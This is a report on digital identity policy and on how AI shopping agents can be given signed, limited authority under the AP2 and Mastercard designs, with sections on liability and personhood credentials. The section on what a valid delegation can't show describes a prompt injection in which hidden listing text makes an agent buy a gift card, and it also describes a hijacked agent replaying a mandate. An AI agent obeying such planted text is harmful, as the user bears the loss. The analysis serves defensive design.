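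The OECD extended the comparison to other G7 members in October 2024, using a similar template. Biometric Update's *G7 digital identity lingo aligned, technical standards not so much* notes that the comparison covered frameworks from Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, and that their terms matched better than their technical standards. Common terms make negotiations easier, but they don't enable a bank to check a digital signature.

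According to the House of Commons Library's *UK–EU summit agreements 2026* (2026), the UK and the EU concluded three agreements at their summit on 20 November 2026, on food and farm standards, emissions trading and a youth scheme. None covers digital identity. Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, describes a planned partnership on cybersecurity, AI and other areas, which could become a forum for negotiating recognition of digital credentials. For now, British and Swiss credentials have no automatic standing in the EU, whereas EU wallet rules extend to Norway.

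### Policies on weaker routes

Governments and regulators can act on the weaker routes without waiting for every jurisdiction to issue a credential. Their main options affect different parts of the criminal's calculation:

| Policy | Effect on the criminal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Require banks to accept wallets | None by itself | Banks pay for software that few customers may use at first |
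| Limit what people can do after using a weaker route | A success is worth less | Honest people without a wallet face delays |
| Let people block other routes in their own name | Success becomes rare against those who sign up | Criminals turn to other victims or attack the unblocking process |
| Give grants to lagging states | None directly, but closer checks on everyone else become affordable | Public cost, and pressure to enroll people quickly |
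| Make the relying party pay for fraud through a weaker route | Success becomes rarer if banks tighten their checks | Banks may turn away people without a credential |

Limits seem the best place to start, because they work even where few people have a wallet. In the first example, suppose a bank set a $150 cap on what a criminal could take from an account opened with a photo. The criminal's expected result would fall from a $180 gain to a $5 loss, even though the photo check would be no better. A customer could lift the cap by presenting a wallet credential, reading a passport chip or visiting a branch. The cap would be hardest on someone without a wallet who has to pay a house deposit this week, so the bank should offer an appointment within a day or two.

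Requiring banks to accept wallets helps prepare for stricter rules. A regulator can't reasonably tell a bank to stop accepting photos as proof of identity until customers have something better to present and the bank has software to read it. The EU has taken this first step for many services, but its rule still lets banks keep a weak alternative beside the wallet.

An identity block would help people who already have a digital credential stop others from using weaker identity checks in their name. Americans can already freeze their credit files, which stops many lenders from approving new credit. An identity block would go further by telling every participating bank to accept only a wallet or a branch visit for that person. A bank can also protect its existing customers on its own. If a customer opened her account with a mobile driver's license (mDL), the bank can record that and refuse a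 photo as proof of identity from anyone who later asks to reset her access.

For new accounts, banks would need a shared register of blocks, which creates a privacy problem. Hashing Social Security numbers wouldn't keep the list secret, because a computer can quickly try all billion possible numbers. An operator could instead answer one query at a time, but it would then learn where people were applying for accounts. The unblocking process would also have to be at least as strong as the block, because criminals would exploit a weaker one, such as a phone call.

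Grants, such as those in the stalled Stop Identity Fraud bill, would help most in states that lack the money or staff to start an mDL program. A legislature should tie the money to the quality of enrollment, so that a state doesn't fill a gap in coverage with credentials that impostors can easily get.

Liability for fraud gives banks a reason to close weak routes themselves. Under rules that American card networks introduced in October 2015, the card issuer or the shop, whichever had not adopted chips, generally had to pay for counterfeit fraud in shops. Chip use rose sharply the next year, though the networks and banks were also promoting chips in other ways.

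Suppose a bank loses $2,000 on each of 500 fraudulent accounts a year, and a stronger identity check that would stop 80 percent of them costs $1.5 million. The check would save only $800,000, so the bank keeps its weaker one. If the bank also had to pay $3,000 for the harm to each person whose identity a criminal used, the stronger check would save $2 million, more than it costs. But the bank could avoid the same losses more cheaply by refusing everyone without a digital identity wallet. A liability rule therefore needs to include a duty to offer those customers another strong way to prove who they are.

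## AI agents acting for a user

A person has to unlock a wallet before it presents a credential, which keeps out bots as well as thieves. But millions of people now let AI agents shop, send email and fill in forms for them. If Maria asks an agent to buy running shoes, the shop and her bank need to know who she is, which agent is acting for her, what it may do, and whether she agreed.

Her mobile driver's license (mDL) answers the first question. By unlocking it, she also agrees to share her data with one website at one moment. But the mDL contains nothing about the agent, so relying parties need some form of delegation, a provable grant of limited authority from the user to the agent.

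### Three ways to let an agent act

The easiest way for Maria to let an agent act for her is to log in and let it use her session, or to give it her password. Most websites need no changes for this, but they can't distinguish the agent from Maria. As a result, they can't limit what the agent does, record which actions were the agent's, or tell a helpful agent from a criminal's program. If her account holds $8,000, a mistake could cost her all of it. Companies often take similar shortcuts with their own agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9 percent of organizations give agents separate identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys.

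Maria could instead approve each important step on her phone. One login standard already works this way. The agent asks the service that manages her login for access, that service sends a prompt to her phone, and the agent gets access only if she agrees. This gives the relying party the best evidence of consent, but someone who receives 30 prompts a day will probably stop reading them. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that the method can keep up with agents that work on their own.

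Approval by wallet is also difficult because the distance check described earlier requires the requesting computer to be near the phone, and many agents run in data centers. A wallet that accepted requests from far away would work with those agents, but it would also again allow the remote-login attack behind much Swedish phone fraud.

A signed delegation avoids constant prompts. Maria approves limits once, and the agent presents them with each request.

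| | Borrowed session | Approval of each step | Signed delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is acting? | The website can't tell | Only if the request names it | The agent proves it with its own key |
| What may it do? | Anything the user can do | The step she approved | Whatever the signed limits allow |
| Did the user agree? | She logged in, and the rest is assumption | Yes, to this step | Yes, to the limits, but she may not have seen the final purchase |
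| How does she stop it? | By ending the session or changing her password | By refusing the next prompt | By revoking the delegation |

Login systems already support basic delegation through "on-behalf-of" tokens, which identify the user and the agent separately. This works when one agent deals with one service. If Maria's agent passes part of a trip booking to a second agent, which passes the payment to a third, each agent should receive narrower permissions than the one before. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets the last service check the whole chain back to Maria.

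A bank could reasonably accept signed delegations for small purchases and require approval in the wallet for large transfers or anything hard to reverse.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Maria wants a particular pair of shoes. She will pay up to $200, gives her AI agent 24 hours to buy them, and wants to be able to cancel. The steps below follow AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification that Google developed. AP2 uses signed permissions called mandates, one for the purchase and another for the payment. The "card provider" here is the bank or wallet company that releases Maria's card details.

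1. The agent drafts the limits: one pair of these shoes, from either of two named shops, for at most $200, within 24 hours. It adds its own public key.
2. A trusted screen shows Maria the limits. This screen must run on ordinary software with no AI model in it, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. She unlocks her phone's key with her fingerprint, and the phone signs both mandates.
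3. That night, the agent finds the shoes for $199. The shop signs the cart, which fixes the item and the price.
4. The agent signs a final version of both mandates with its own key. Each includes a hash of the cart, so nobody can substitute a different cart later.
5. The card provider checks the signatures and the payment limits, then issues a payment token for this purchase only.
6. The shop checks that the cart is unchanged and that Maria allowed this item and this shop. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.
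7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

| What | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The limits on the purchase | Maria's phone | The shop |
| The limits on the payment | Maria's phone | The card provider, and the card network if it takes part |
| The cart | The shop | The agent's platform, and the shop again when the agent returns it |
| The final purchase and payment | The agent | The shop, the card provider and the payment processor |

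The card provider should release the money only if:

both signatures are valid, and amount ≤ $200, and time ≤ expiry, and earlier uses = 0, and Maria has not revoked the mandate

The signed files are enough to check the first three conditions but not the last two, because the agent can copy a mandate. AP2 forbids the agent to present a mandate again unless the first attempt failed, but a hijacked agent would ignore that rule. If it presented the same mandate to both shops at once, each would receive a valid request for $199, and Maria could pay $398. Only the card provider would see both requests, so it has to track how often the mandate is used. Maria would also cancel through the card provider, which could then refuse to issue a token.

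Short lifetimes limit the damage if revocation fails. The sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* has the same $200 cap and a $199 purchase but expires after one hour.

In that sample, the key that signs the limits belongs to the company that provides the agent. AP2 allows this if the company is on the relying party's trusted list. The shop must then rely on the company's claim that Maria agreed, and anyone who took over the company's key could sign mandates for all its customers. For anything beyond small purchases, a relying party should require the limits to be signed with the user's own key.

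The card provider also has to know that the key belongs to Maria, and a state-issued credential could help confirm this. In Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a similar design, the card provider first signs a record that ties the user's card to a key on her phone. The record lasts about a year and identifies her by details such as an email address and the last four digits of the card. If an impostor persuaded the provider to register his phone as hers, his agent would present valid delegations. This fraud would be much harder if the provider asked for an mDL before registering the phone.

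### How far the standards have come

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. According to the FIDO Alliance, version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the user is away. Mastercard's design, Verifiable Intent, is at an earlier stage, draft version 0.1. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two as complementary, with AP2 setting out how the parties communicate a permission and Verifiable Intent how they prove it.

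Google and Mastercard contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The alliance says members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on delegation to agents, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its group on payments. AP2 was still in early pilots in July, according to *AP2*, a guide by the software vendor Lumar.

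The work is still unfinished. For example, AP2's documentation is inconsistent about the unit for the spending cap. It defines the cap as a whole number of cents, so $200 appears as 20000 in the sample, but another example on the same page gives a cap of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A card provider whose software misread the unit could treat a $200 cap as $20,000.

Broader work on agent identity is no further along. The OpenID Foundation thinks existing login standards can support agents that work inside one organization or help users reach their own data. Its *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* says networks of connected agents are harder to support, and describes an extension for acting on someone else's behalf. In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) approved two working drafts. One covers what a system should do when an agent needs someone's approval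 to continue, and the other covers which tools an agent may use.

Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts before a single working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One of the more practical IETF drafts, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), applies existing login standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Otsuka and colleagues noted that the security section of an earlier version was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

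NIST has not yet built anything that a bank could copy. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a laboratory project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper covers how organizations should identify and control agents that can reach their systems, so the project may not cover a shopper's agent. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, the notice for a talk by Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the project as "planned".

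### What a valid delegation can't show

An AI agent reads web pages, emails and product listings, and it can mistake text in them for instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text meant to change what the agent does. Suppose a listing at one of Maria's two shops contains hidden text saying that her shoes are sold out and that she wants a $199 gift card instead. If the agent buys the card, Maria's signature is still genuine, the agent's key is still the right one, and the price is still under the cap.

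Otsuka and colleagues explain that better credentials don't solve this problem because they can establish which agent is making a request, but not whether someone has tampered with its instructions or what it will do next. One draft agent-identity protocol at the IETF (2026) explicitly leaves prompt injection out of its scope, though it notes that revoking a compromised agent limits how long an attack lasts.

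Narrow limits help more. AP2 lets Maria list the exact items the agent may buy, and the shop must then reject a gift card that isn't on the list. Mastercard's design lets software enforce limits on the amount and the seller, but treats brand, color and size only as background information. An open request such as "a good tennis racket under $300" therefore leaves much more room for manipulation, and people most want agents for this kind of task.

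An attacker can also tamper with the limits before Maria signs them. Her agent drafts them, so a hijacked agent could request permission to spend $2,000 at any shop. The trusted screen will show her those terms accurately, but it protects her only if she reads them.

Some researchers want relying parties to check the agent itself as well as its credentials. In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents answer challenges about their current state, such as their context and workload. Delays on a test network were a matter of seconds. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines a fingerprint of the AI model, a record of its behavior and time-limited permission from a person. These checks could reveal that someone had swapped one model for another. They are less likely to catch an unwanted gift card purchase, because the model would be the right one and its behavior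 would look like ordinary shopping.

### Proving that someone is a person

A forum or ticket seller may only need to stop one person from running 10,000 accounts, without learning who each user is. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a credential for this purpose. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one. Holders can prove to a website that they are real people without giving their names, and different websites can't link a holder's activity. The researchers suggested that people could also use the credential to show that an AI agent acts for a real person.

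*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a scheme that builds on the EU wallet. Once per period, Maria's wallet would prove to a token issuer that it holds valid state identity data. The issuer would give her browser a fixed number of tokens, signed "blind" so that it couldn't recognize them later. Her browser would spend one token to start a session at each participating website. The website would learn only that a person vouches for the visitor. It wouldn't have to register as a relying party, because only the token issuer would deal with the wallet.

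Porcelli's design doesn't block AI agents. A user can let an agent use their tokens, and the website can't distinguish the agent from the user. The design does limit how many visitors one person can send, which could make it harder to flood a site with fake visitors. It would do little against impersonation, because a scammer is also a real person and can get tokens legitimately. A token also doesn't show what an agent is allowed to do, so a shop would still need a delegation from the user.

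The limit on tokens per person isn't enforceable yet. The issuer would count tokens per pseudonym, but the current design for EU wallets lets a user delete one pseudonym and create another, so one person could get more tokens than the limit allows.

### Renting out a credential

People can also sell their tokens. Porcelli cites a study of Idena, a network that tested whether its members were human. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of the accounts, and many of the people behind those accounts had been paid to let others use their keys. Porcelli also cites research on a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks for human workers. The tasks include credential fraud and getting around authentication, and the median payment is $25.

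Suppose someone rents out a week's tokens for $25:

Cost per fake visitor = rent ÷ tokens per person

With one token per website, each fake visitor to a site would cost a criminal $25. But in the version that current wallets could support, Maria needs enough tokens for everything she does online, which comes to 210 a week if she opens 30 sessions a day. A criminal who rented them all could use them on a single website, at about 12 cents per fake visitor.

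Anonymity makes renting less risky for the seller. A woman who lends her mDL to a criminal puts her name on the account he opens, so the police can find her, as they can a money mule. Anonymous tokens don't reveal who sold them, even when the website reports abuse. Researchers have designed some tokens that reveal the seller's identity if overused and others that let the buyer steal a valuable secret from the seller, but Porcelli notes that neither design is a standard.

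Porcelli acknowledges two objections that better cryptography wouldn't remove. The scheme excludes people without an EU wallet, including residents of other countries. It also gives the state new power over access to websites, since a government could stop someone from getting more tokens by revoking their identity data. Websites could reduce both problems by letting visitors with tokens skip a puzzle, while keeping another way in for visitors without them.

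### Who is bound, and who pays

Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, so courts will have to apply older rules.

The EU's 2024 regulation requires that users have sole control over presenting their wallet data. Giving an agent the wallet's PIN would conflict with that. A signed delegation fits better, because the user decides what the agent may do, but the regulation doesn't address whether this is allowed. Electronic signatures raise the same problem, because the signer must keep sole control of the signing key. An agent could prepare a loan agreement, but the borrower should sign it herself.

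EU wallets can also identify a person who represents someone else, such as a daughter acting for her father or a director acting for a company. Software has no legal personality, so an AI agent can't be a representative in this sense. Whether the agent's purchases bind its user depends mostly on each country's contract law.

American law is clearer on this question. Traditional agency law treats a computer program as a tool, because only a person can legally be an agent. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts without human review. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, the software's action must also be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Maria would therefore probably be bound by a $199 purchase within her limits. It is less clear whether she would be bound by a $350 charge. Her signed cap would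 show that she had not agreed to it, but AP2 sends the cap to the card provider and not to the shop, so the shop might argue that the agent appeared to have her permission.

Payment rules determine who initially bears the loss. In the United States, a debit payment generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank might use this rule against a customer who shared her password with an AI agent, though it is unclear whether "person" covers the software or the company behind it. For credit cards, federal law caps the customer's loss from unauthorized use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if whoever used the card appeared to have her permission.

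In the EU, a bank must generally refund an unauthorized payment, and the customer loses at most €50 unless she was grossly negligent or dishonest. EU rules also require a customer's approval of an online payment to cover a specific amount and payee. Permission for an agent to spend "up to €200 at either of two shops" specifies neither. The bank could ask her to approve the final price, but then the agent couldn't complete the purchase alone. Or the shop could charge her under a permission she approved earlier, as subscription services do. If that permission didn't state an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably expect, she can usually claim a refund within eight weeks.

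Neither AP2 nor Mastercard's design covers how to resolve disputes. The table gives likely outcomes for Maria under existing principles, but a court or card network could decide otherwise.

| What went wrong | Who probably pays first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text led the agent to buy the wrong thing within her limits | Maria | She authorized payments of that kind, though she may have a claim against the shop or the agent's provider |
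| The card provider approved $350 against a $200 cap | The card provider | Its own check should have failed |
| The shop sold an item that was not on her list | The shop | It had to compare the cart with the list |
| The agent paid after she revoked the mandate | The card provider | It knew that she had withdrawn permission |
| The agent's provider signed without asking her | The card provider, which may recover the money from the agent's provider | She never agreed |

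The first case is the hardest on users, because nobody else has clearly broken a rule. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose agent wasted €200. Lawmakers could make the agent's provider share such losses, which would give it a financial reason to reduce prompt injection. The provider is better placed to do this than its customers are.

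### When the parties are in different countries

Suppose Camille, who lives in Lyon, uses a Californian company's AI agent to buy shoes from a British shop. If the company markets its agent in France, she generally keeps the protection of French consumer law and can sue in France, even if the contract chooses California law. But collecting on a French judgment in California would cost far more than the shoes.

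Camille's French bank would have to decide whether she authorized the payment. If the Californian company signed the mandate with its own key, the bank would rely on a foreign company that no EU authority supervises as an issuer of identity. The bank would need a list of agent providers it can trust, and someone would have to maintain that list across borders. A mandate signed with a key on Camille's phone would avoid this problem, since the bank could check the key when she registered it.

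For small purchases, the card networks' rules will probably matter more than any of these laws. Networks such as Mastercard and Visa already reverse disputed payments between banks in different countries, and they could assign losses from agents' mistakes to whichever party failed to check the agent's mandate.

Card networks can reverse a disputed payment, but government forms have no equivalent system. If an AI agent files a false tax return for someone in France, the authorities will hold that person responsible. A tax office could let agents prepare returns but require taxpayers to approve the final version in their digital identity wallets.
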